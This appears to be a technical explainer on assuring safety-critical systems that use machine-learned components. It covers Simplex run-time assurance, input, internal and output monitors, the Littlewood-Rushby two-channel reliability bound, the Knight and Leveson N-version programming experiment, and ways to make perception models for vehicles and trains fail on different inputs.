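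Simplex also assumes that the monitor receives the true state. Sensors can measure the angle of a rod directly, but a vehicle's state includes where people are. If the monitor gets this information from the same model that the advanced controller uses, both will treat the road as clear when the model fails to detect a child in it.

### Run-time assurance in aircraft

Engineers call this kind of protection run-time assurance, because it works while the system is running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex for learned systems that are too complex to verify fully. Earlier testing helps set the monitor's thresholds, and earlier verification supplies the rules that the monitor enforces.

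A backup for an aircraft may itself be too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that verification with checks during operation. In a case study with groups of F-16s, they proved that the architecture prevented collisions even though its neural network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. The proof holds only if the aircraft behave as they do in the mathematical model.

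Plans for real flights have added further protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one of two aircraft in formation. Run-time assurance would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would watch throughout, ready to take over. The plan also restricted flights to daylight and required the team to simulate every scenario first.

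### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can observe the model's inputs, its internal state or its outputs. Adelard describes all three, and Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) base their safety case template for autonomous systems on them.

An input monitor checks that the system is within its operational design domain. This is easy if the domain is defined by things that can be measured, such as light level or position on a map. It is much harder to check that an image is clear enough for the model to interpret. Designers can narrow the domain to conditions that a simple sensor can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter.

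Developers can also train a detector to recognise unfamiliar inputs. But the detector learns what is familiar from the same kind of data as the model, so it tends to share the model's weaknesses. If the model misclassifies a person lying in the road as a shadow because its training images showed only shadows there, the detector may classify the image as familiar for the same reason. Every such method also assumes that the training data match real use, which is often the assumption that has failed. Adelard advises against relying heavily on these detectors.

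Monitors that check the model's internal state have a similar problem. They may use the model's confidence score, or check whether its answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. But if nothing in the network distinguishes the person from a shadow, small changes to the image will not alter the answer, and the monitor will classify the mistake as reliable.

An output monitor can be more independent, especially if it has its own sensor. It might reject a track in which a pedestrian moves 30 metres between two video frames. It will miss plausible errors, such as wrongly reporting an empty road, unless other evidence contradicts them. The lidar guard therefore compares the network's output with a separate measurement of the road.

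### A parallel channel for driverless trains

Unlike a guard or monitor, which supervises the model, a parallel conventional channel works independently of it, using its own sensor to produce its own command. The radar channel in the driverless vehicle, for example, still works if the camera model crashes, responds late or detects nothing. The pair can fail if heavy rain affects both sensors, both channels lose power, or the shared brakes stop working. Their false alarms also add up, because either channel can stop the vehicle.

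German researchers have explored such combinations for driverless trains in the safe.trAIn project. According to *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), the project aimed to build a safety argument for a regional train that uses AI to detect obstacles, and no standard at the time described how to develop such a system. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes one of the system's components, a model that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track.

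In *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, Thomas and Conrad (2025) report that the project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Its safety argument relies on a tailored development process, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the model's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. Thomas and Conrad expect individual learned components to reach only low levels of safety integrity. They recommend compensating with other measures, such as pairing learned components with conventional ones or checking results against maps and the train's measured position.

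A pair could meet the 1% target if the model failed on 10% of demands and the conventional part caught 90% of those failures. If the conventional part caught only 70%, the pair would fail on 3% of demands. Thomas and Conrad cite a study that found human drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, so the target may be less lenient than it looks. The study's figure is not directly comparable with the target, though, because a train often cannot stop in time even if its driver or detector sees the obstacle immediately.

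*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a more elaborate design for slow freight trains. The design has three modules, each with two channels, and a voter that combines their results, and it uses both neural networks and conventional image processing. The paper concludes that this design could justify high confidence despite realistic errors in the neural networks. But the calculation treats the three modules as independent, and fog could hide an obstacle from all three at once.

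### A simple channel that may be free of faults

These calculations all depend on how often two channels fail together, which is hard to measure. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to avoid this problem when channel A is complex and will sometimes fail, but channel B is so simple that it may have no faults.

Their work grew out of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut down the reactor.

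Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is therefore no higher than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
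3. Whether B is imperfect does not depend on the demand. If *p*A is known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing more about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

This gives the bound:

probability of system failure ≤ *p*A × *p*B

If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a one in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

Because *p*B is not a failure rate, the bound does not require the channels to fail independently. It holds even if an imperfect B fails on exactly the same demands as A.

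The result suits a learned component paired with a simple conventional one, because each needs only the kind of evidence that developers can collect for it. They can estimate the model's failure rate by testing it on representative demands, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about one in 10,000. They can do little to show that a model is perfect, but they can analyse a few hundred lines of conventional code and perhaps prove them correct. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *p*B between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible, though they admit that no one has much experience of estimating it.

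### The limits of the bound

Assessors do not know the true values of *p*A and *p*B, and one mistake could make both estimates too low. For example, the designers of both channels may have misunderstood what the system must do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, *C*, for the probability of a fault that defeats both:

probability of system failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B

They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*. With the figures above, the total is about two in 100,000. Improving both channels to one in 10,000 would reduce the product to one in 100 million, but *C* would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

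Another approach, which Littlewood developed with Andrey Povyakalo, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p*A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The two doubts need not be independent, but this leaves a 15% chance that the claim is wrong.

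Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, found that updating these estimates with test results keeps them cautious if neither channel fails in testing, but can make them too optimistic if one does. The method assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A fails, so if A fails in a test and B works, it follows that B is perfect and the system will never fail. A learned channel is almost certain to fail in some tests, so assessors should not rely on such results alone to decide whether B is perfect.

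The most important restriction is that B must be able to handle every demand. If a radar program is known to miss some children, it is certainly imperfect, so *p*B is 1 and the bound is no better than that for the model alone. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a program with known gaps would not qualify as quasi-perfect either.

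A developer can still use the bound for part of the task. Suppose 90% of demands involve stationary obstacles within the range and speed for which engineers have analysed the conventional channel. The model fails on 1% of all demands, inside and outside that group, and there is a 1% chance that the conventional channel is imperfect within it. Leaving out shared causes, the bound is:

(0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

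The 10% of demands outside the group account for more than 90% of the total. Widening the range of demands that the conventional channel handles would help far more than further proof that it is perfect within its current range.

### False stops and lost performance

A guard can also intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and gives a false alarm on one check in 100,000. It would stop the vehicle unnecessarily about once every three hours. If the vehicle meets ten demands an hour and the model fails on 1% of them, the guard is needed only once every ten hours. More than three quarters of its stops would be unnecessary.

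False alarms matter even more for a function that rarely acts, because they can happen at any time and real demands are few. Littlewood and Rushby therefore argue that a monitor needs strong evidence against false alarms as well as misses, unless a false alarm does little harm. A needless stop on a train, for example, can injure standing passengers. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking among the safety goals for driverless trains.

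Monitors sometimes raise false alarms during emergencies. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when a monitor received data showing that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered that rate implausible, so the monitor classified the data as a data bus failure and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' main displays. The data were correct, and the monitor had worked as specified.

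Suppressing alarms can be just as dangerous. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 lost power because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers was still giving correct commands, but they never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers probably added the condition to prevent false warnings. They argue that a better monitor would have checked the distribution of fuel between the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of a false alarm.

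Even a guard that never gives a false alarm can reduce performance. The lidar guard's guarantee holds only if the vehicle stays below the safe speed, which falls in fog as the sensor's range shrinks. When the guard intervenes, it can only brake, so the vehicle stops behind an obstacle that it might have driven around. In a test without deliberate faults, the guard caused some extra braking in response to a car in the next lane.

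Designers can reduce these drawbacks by slowing the vehicle before stopping it, or by returning control to the model once the danger has passed. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that returns control in this way and also retrains the neural controller during operation, so that it should need fewer interventions. Its examples include a rover and an artificial pancreas. However, if the safety case relies on a measured failure rate, the developer should retrain the controller offline and test it again before putting it back into service.

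## Why independently written programs fail together

Unlike a car, an airliner cannot stop mid-journey, so engineers who want redundancy for a function like flight control have to build the whole function more than once and hope the versions do not share mistakes.

Independently written programs fail together more often than they would by chance because some demands are harder than others for everyone. This applies to both learned models and handwritten code.

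### N-version programming

In N-version programming, N separate teams each write a program from the same specification. The programs all run on the same inputs, and a voter compares their outputs. With three versions, the voter uses any answer that at least two of them agree on, so a mistake in one version does no harm. With two versions, a disagreement shows only that something is wrong, so the system needs a safe response such as shutting down.

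The idea dates back to at least 1834, when an article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine recommended having separate "computers" (then a job title) do the same calculation, preferably by different methods (quoted in Avizienis, 1990, *Software Fault Tolerance*). Avizienis began developing the modern technique at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) in 1975. He based it on the "fundamental conjecture" that independent programming would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults in two or more versions. Under his rules, the programming teams may not communicate with each other, and a coordinating team answers their questions in writing. Managers can also require the teams to use different languages, algorithms or tools.

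If three versions each failed on one demand in 1,000 and also failed independently, a majority would be wrong on only about three demands in a million. Some supporters concluded that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists. Others proposed testing two versions by checking only that they agreed, reasoning that both were unlikely to make the same mistake.

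Writing N programs costs about N times as much as writing one, so for a long time N-version programming mostly interested people working on safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because AI-written programs are cheap.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment that tested whether versions of a program fail independently. Students wrote versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

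The experiment went as follows:

1. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification. An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten it. They told the students not to discuss the work and answered questions by email.
2. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs. The finished program then had to pass 200 random tests. Every program faced a different set, because a single set might have removed the same faults from all of them.
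3. The researchers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests. They counted a failure if any of a version's 241 outputs differed from the reference or if the version crashed.

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000.

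If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many and 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Three or more versions failed together on 704 tests, when independent failures at the same individual rates would have caused this less than once. On two tests, eight of the 27 versions failed.

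Some pairs of versions provided no useful redundancy. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed all of the same tests. A system using the two as redundant channels, either of which could act alone, would have been no more reliable than version 8.

### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them appeared in more than one program. The faults unique to one program were often slips. For example, one programmer forgot to set a function's return value in one case, so the function returned whatever was in memory.

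The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but sometimes gave wrong results in borderline cases because the programs worked with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers forgot one of these two cases. This mistake made one version fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first version also failed all 37. Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical methods and geometry rather than to the specification, and keeping the programmers apart could not have filled those gaps.

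Programs that share a fault do not always fail together. The cosine fault appeared in four versions but made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) also found that apparently different mistakes could cause correlated failures, because some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the problem.

Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes another way in which unrelated mistakes can cause coincident failures. Suppose two versions of a program must each raise an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If one condition is true and both versions detect it, both raise the alarm, even if they are wrong about another condition. Such a mistake affects the output only when all the other conditions are false. Because both versions receive the same input, an input that makes those conditions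 false can expose different mistakes in both versions at once.

For example, suppose the other conditions are all false on 10% of demands, and each version independently makes an internal mistake on 1% of demands. Each version then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail together on one in 100,000 (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01), which is ten times the one in a million that multiplying their failure rates would give. The anti-missile program combined many conditions in this way, so Bishop suggests it may have been close to a worst case.

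### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming properly, because students had written the programs for a class without a prescribed method and there were too few acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the critics' own published definition. The 200 acceptance tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and the programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.

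The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for a later flight-control project at UCLA. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which would have made the versions more alike.

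The six versions in the UCLA project contained 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair. This seemed to contradict the experiment, but the project's published papers counted shared faults and did not report how often the versions failed together. A NASA project involving four universities and 20 versions tested the hypothesis that versions fail independently and, like the experiment, rejected it. Kelly, one of the critics, was part of the team.

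The use of students is a more serious limitation, since no one has repeated the experiment with 27 professional teams. The limited evidence available does not suggest that experience solves the problem. One Irvine programmer had more than ten years of professional experience, but the failures in that programmer's version still correlated with those of a Virginia student who had none. In a European project that Bishop describes, experienced teams in three countries each wrote a simple reactor protection program. When the researchers tested the programs against each other, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and two of the faults appeared in two versions.

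Knight and Leveson were therefore right that developers cannot assume independence. Their critics had a point about the development process, because later projects that controlled it more tightly produced fewer shared faults. Bishop reports that in a flight-control project involving Rockwell, three versions with a majority vote failed on average about one-thirteenth as often as a single version. He puts the improvement in the NASA project at only fourfold, although it would be about thirtyfold based on the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply.

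Redundancy helped in the original experiment too. A single version failed on about 0.07% of tests on average, and a group of three on about 0.004%. The rate for groups was still more than 30 times the roughly 0.0001% expected if versions failed independently. These figures are averages, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

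### Why difficulty matters

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically why versions fail together even if the teams never communicate. If a very large number of teams wrote a program from the same specification, θ(*x*) would be the proportion of these programs that fail on demand *x*. An easy demand might have a θ of zero, while a demand on which half of the programs fail has a θ of 0.5.

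A developer who commissions two versions is in effect picking two programs at random from this population. The probability that both fail follows in three steps:

1. On a given demand *x*, each version fails with probability θ(*x*). Because the teams worked separately, the probability that both fail on it is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
2. In use, the demand is not known in advance. The probability that both fail is therefore the average of θ² over all demands, weighted by how often each occurs. This average is written E[θ²].
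3. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between demands, is defined as E[θ²] − E[θ]². Rearranging this gives:

probability that both versions fail = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E[θ] is the average failure probability of one version, so E[θ]² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The variance of θ is the amount by which this figure underestimates the actual probability. It is positive unless every demand is equally difficult, so two versions developed in the same way will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts, however strictly the teams are kept apart.

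Suppose 1% of demands are hard, with a θ of 0.5, and the other 99% have a θ of 0.001. On average, one version fails with probability:

(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.99 × 0.001) = 0.00599, or about 0.006

Independence would put the joint failure probability at 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The true figure is:

(0.01 × 0.5²) + (0.99 × 0.001²) = 0.0025

The two versions fail together about 70 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and almost all of these joint failures occur on the hard demands. If one version fails, there is an 83% chance that the demand was hard, so the probability that the other version also fails on it rises from 0.6% to about 42%.

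In this example either version can act alone, and majority voting would do much worse. On the hard demands, each version is as likely to be wrong as right, so the majority is wrong half the time, however many versions vote. The system would fail on at least 0.5% of demands, hardly better than the 0.6% for one version. If more than half of all programs would fail on a demand, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

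Even moderate variation in difficulty can greatly increase the number of versions needed for a reliable majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee considered versions that fail on average on two inputs in 10,000, with only 10% of programs failing on the hardest inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough for a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs. With this variation in difficulty, it would take 17. The distribution of difficulty was hypothetical, because no one had measured a real one.

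### Using two development methods

The model assumes that all the teams work in the same way, so their programs are equally likely to fail on any given demand. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended it to versions developed by different methods, where a method is the whole set of constraints on a team, such as its programming language and how it tests. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (Baudry and Monperrus, 2014) distinguishes this enforced diversity from the random diversity that comes from simply having teams work independently.

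If method A produces programs that fail on demand *x* with probability θA(*x*), and method B with probability θB(*x*), then:

probability that both versions fail = E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the demands that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, in which case the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

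Suppose each method finds 1% of demands hard, as before, but not the same 1%. There are now three groups of demands: 1% that are hard only for A, 1% that are hard only for B, and 98% that are easy for both. The joint failure probability is:

(0.01 × 0.5 × 0.001) + (0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5) + (0.98 × 0.001²) = 0.000011

That is less than a third of the independence figure and less than 1/200 of the figure for a single method, although each version is exactly as reliable as before. But the benefit depends on how completely the hard demands differ.

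| Share of A's hard demands that are also hard for B | Probability that both versions fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 70 times as high |
| Half | 0.0013 | 35 times as high |
| One tenth | 0.00026 | 7 times as high |
| None | 0.000011 | 0.3 times as high |

Even if the methods share only a tenth of their hard demands, those shared demands account for nearly all the joint failures. To match the independence figure, the methods would have to share no more than 1% of their hard demands.

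A project manager who wants redundant versions to fail on different demands therefore has to change what the teams find difficult. Moving a team to another building does not do that, and changing the programming language may not either. In the anti-missile experiment, programmers overlooked that three points can form an angle of 180 degrees. A different language would not have prevented that mistake, but an algorithm that did not use angles might have.

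Developers also have to consider how reliable each method's programs are. If a second method's programs tend to fail on different demands but are much less reliable overall, pairing the two methods can give a less reliable system than using two programs made with the better method. Littlewood and Miller's analysis shows that mixing methods can also make a system with two-out-of-three voting less reliable.

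Negative covariance is possible, but developers should not count on it. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in the data from the anti-missile experiment. They found a negative correlation only in a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors, and they see no way at present to justify assuming one in a real application.

A developer also cannot calculate the covariance in advance, because estimating θ for even one demand would take many independently written programs. The models describe the average pair, and a particular pair may be much better or worse. They show which design choices are likely to help, but the developer still has to measure how often the chosen versions fail together. For the most demanding functions, even that measurement is impossible. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical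 Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability.

The same caution applies to learned components. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov recommend diversity in driverless vehicles but advise developers to base estimates of correlated failure on experimental data where they can.

### Airbus and other users

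Airbus adopted diverse software for flight controls despite these doubts. On the A310, two programs running on different microprocessors control the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects after a short delay. Disconnecting is safe because the crew has backup procedures for flying and landing the aircraft.

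Airbus's later flight-control systems must keep working when a fault occurs. Bishop explains that their computers work in pairs with different software, one monitoring the other. If their outputs differ by more than a permitted margin, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over, so the aircraft keeps its flight controls. But if both computers in a pair make the same mistake, their outputs will match and the pair will stay in control.

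Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, but that certification did not rely on it. The diversity was an additional reason for confidence in aircraft that depended on software more than any earlier airliner. No one therefore had to assume that the versions failed independently, which is the mistake Knight and Leveson warned about.

Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements. Both manufacturers did use different types of processor. The disagreement over software was partly about which faults matter more. Separate teams can protect against coding mistakes, but not against a wrong requirement that they share.

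Other industries chose applications in which disagreement between programs is easy to handle. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the results differed. Canada's CANDU nuclear reactors have two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, so either can shut down the reactor without the other.

By 2001, according to Littlewood and colleagues, no one had reported a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. This is only weak evidence that diversity works. The versions sometimes disagreed, but hardware faults or harmless differences in calculation may have caused some of this. Manufacturers had also published too little data to show whether a single version built on the same budget would have been just as safe.

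Bishop recommends considering diversity at the level of the whole system, for example by having two protection systems detect the same danger in different ways. One system might shut down a reactor when the temperature is too high and the other when the pressure is too high, so a mistake in the temperature requirement need not affect the pressure system. Littlewood and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee independent failures, because an unusual accident may be hard for the designers of both systems to foresee.

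## Making learned perception models fail on different inputs

A second learned model is much easier to produce than a second handwritten program. A developer can change one number, rerun the training and have new weights the next day. But the new model learns from the same images and labels and uses the same camera, so it may well miss the same pedestrians. To make the two models fail on different inputs, the developer has to change what makes inputs difficult for the second one, as with handwritten programs.

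The table lists seven things a developer can change, roughly in order of how many shared causes of failure each removes.

| Change | What the models no longer share | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Starting weights | Data, labels, architecture, objective, camera and task |
| Order or subset of the training data | Some individual examples | Gaps and labelling errors that run through the whole collection |
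| Architecture | The way they process an image | Data, labels, camera and often pretraining |
| Training objective | The errors that training penalises most | Data, labels and camera |
| Independently collected and labelled data | Gaps and mistakes peculiar to one collection | Scenes too rare for either collection, and the limits of the camera |
| Input or sensor | The viewpoint or physical limits of one sensor | Hidden objects, and weather that affects both sensors |
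| Task definition | The definition of what to detect | Errors in the overall requirement |

Each change removes only the causes in its row. For example, a model trained for a different task will still fail in the dark if it uses the same camera.

### Retraining the same network

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network, each trained from different random starting weights. The system averages their outputs. Deep ensembles are usually more accurate than a single copy, and they tend to give better confidence scores because the average score falls when the copies disagree.

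Neither benefit shows that the ensemble removes dangerous coincident errors. Suppose a vehicle meets 10,000 demands. Every copy is right on 9,600 of them. Another 300 are borderline, and each copy independently gets 20% of them wrong. Every copy is wrong on the last 100 because all of them learned the wrong answer from the training data. A single copy fails on 160 demands, and a majority vote of five copies fails on about 117. The failure rate falls by about a quarter, but the 100 shared failures remain no matter how many copies are added.

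Confidence scores have a similar limit. The copies often disagree about an unfamiliar image because their training didn't determine the answer, and this disagreement is a useful warning. But if every copy learned the same mistake from the training data, they can all give a wrong answer with a confidence score of 99%.

Developers can also shuffle the training data or give each copy a different random sample of it. In bagging, a common method, each sample contains about 63% of the distinct examples, so some copies will have learned from a rare example that others have not. Resampling cannot add scenes that are missing from the original data. Each copy may also perform worse because it has fewer distinct examples to learn from.

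### Changing the architecture

Most image models are either convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring patches of the image, or transformers, which compare all parts of the image with one another. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) tested both kinds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. When they drew lines across the photographs, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, fell from 75.9% to 35.0%, while one transformer's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 61.3%. Architecture affects how well a model copes with damaged images, but these averages do not show whether two architectures fail on different images.

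Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, measured how often different networks misread the same images. They trained three convolutional networks of different designs on German traffic signs and tested them on 12,630 images. The networks misread between 4% and 8% of the signs. In an average pair, the shared errors were 44% of the weaker network's errors. These figures imply that both networks in a pair were wrong on about 3.4% of images, compared with about 0.4% if their errors had been independent. Adding a second architecture therefore roughly halved the failure rate.

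Combining a transformer with convolutional networks may not help much either. In *Exploiting Transformer Models in Three-version Image Classification Systems*, Afrin and Machida (2024) grouped one transformer with two convolutional networks and accepted any answer that at least two of the three gave. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best group was right on 98.67% of the images it answered, while the best transformer alone scored 98.69%.

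On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the group gave no answer for 3.9% of the images and was right on 93.4% of the rest, while the transformer alone was right on 91.8% of all images. Out of 10,000 images, using the group reduced wrong answers from 825 to about 640, but it also reduced right answers from 9,175 to about 8,975. The group may still be the better choice if the system can stop safely when it has no answer. But the transformer might have done as well alone if it had declined to answer when its confidence was low, which Afrin and Machida did not test.

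*Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes three networks that mark the track ahead of a train. They have different architectures but use the same camera, training images and labels. The researchers combined them by a majority vote on each pixel and scored how much the marked area overlapped the real track. The vote scored higher than the best of the three networks on 32% of the 2,328 test images, and higher than the second-best on almost 85%.

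These results are weak evidence of safety. Most of the test images were easy, and the two better networks already scored above 0.98 out of 1 on more than half of them, so many of the improvements must have been tiny corrections along the edge of the track. The thresholds were also chosen using the test images. Safety depends on how often the networks lose the track altogether on the same image, which the comparison does not show. Darkness affected all three networks in one tunnel, where one reported with 100% confidence that there was no track and the other two found only part of it.

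### Changing the training objective

The training objective is the formula that scores a model's errors during training. A developer could penalize a missed person ten times as heavily as a false alarm in one model but not in another. The two models would then differ in how often they miss people and how often they raise false alarms, but both would still depend on the same images and labels.

Some training objectives directly reward models for differing from each other. Rosales and colleagues trained groups of three ResNet-50 networks, rewarding each network for differing from the group's prediction. This did not make the groups more robust to damaged images. One reason may be that when the group's prediction is right, a network can differ from it only by making a worse one. An objective that balanced the group's errors against each member's errors did better on three of the four kinds of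 damage tested.

They also tried rewarding networks for basing their answers on different pixels, which should make the networks harder to mislead at the same time. But training became unstable, and the group reached an accuracy of only 63.7%. A group of three different architectures, trained in the ordinary way, reached 78.2% and gave more varied answers on the images it got wrong.

### Shared data, labels and backbones

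Voting can compensate for bad training data if the errors in the data are random. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021) damaged training sets at random and trained seven architectures on each. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote with that of the best single network.

| Training data | Traffic signs: vote | Traffic signs: best network | CIFAR-10: vote | CIFAR-10: best network |
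|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 92.4% | 94.7% | 90.3% | 92.8% |
| 30% of examples duplicated | 92.0% | 93.2% | 86.9% | 84.6% |
| 30% of examples removed | 88.3% | 86.4% | 82.0% | 79.4% |
| 30% of labels wrong | 91.6% | 89.0% | 79.9% | 72.7% |

The best network alone did better than the vote when the data was undamaged, but the vote was clearly better when labels were wrong, because the networks tended to make different mistakes. For example, when half the labels were corrupted, four of the seven networks misread a 70 km/h sign, but each mistook it for a different sign.

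Real labelling errors are often systematic. For example, if the instructions tell labellers to mark pedestrians and cyclists but don't mention people on scooters, every network will learn to ignore people on scooters, and voting won't correct the error because all the networks make it. If the test set was labelled using the same instructions, these misses will be scored as correct.

To remove this shared cause, a second team has to write its own labelling instructions and label its own images, preferably from different places and cameras. Both teams can still miss the same rare scene. Suppose a person lying in the road appears in one in 100,000 images, and each team collects 50,000 at random. The chance that neither collection contains an example is 37%, the same as if one team had collected all 100,000. For rare dangers, the teams need to search for examples or stage them.

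Some scenes are also difficult whatever the training data. When Chan and colleagues removed 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy fell more for cats than for any other class, and the same combination of networks tended to misclassify them. They suggest adding specialist models that learn from more examples of the difficult classes. That might help with cats, but the developer must know which classes are difficult before training the specialists.

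Pretraining is a less visible shared cause of failure. Developers often start with a backbone, a network that has already learned general visual features from a large image collection, and then train it further for their own task. If two models use the same backbone with the same weights, and the backbone does not distinguish a grey coat from a grey road, both models may fail to detect a person wearing that coat. Using different backbones helps less if they learned from the same images. All five models in Afrin and Machida's experiment were pretrained on ImageNet, which may be one reason combining them helped so little. Developers buying models from two suppliers should therefore ask each which backbone and pretraining data it used.

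### Adding cameras and sensors

Even a single model can give different answers if it receives two different images of the same scene. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, gives a simple way to compare this input diversity with the diversity that comes from using different models. It uses three quantities:

- *f* is the probability that a model is wrong. For simplicity, both models have the same *f* here.
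- α is the share of one model's errors that the other model also makes on the same image.
- β is the probability that a model is wrong on the second camera's image if it was wrong on the first.

A pair fails only if both of its answers are wrong. With *f* = 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the results are as follows.

| Arrangement | Failure probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one camera | *f* | 20% |
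| Two models, one camera | α*f* | 10% |
| One model, two cameras | β*f* | 8% |
| Two models, each with its own camera | *f* × [αβ + (1 − β) × *f*(1 − α) / (1 − *f*)] | 5.5% |

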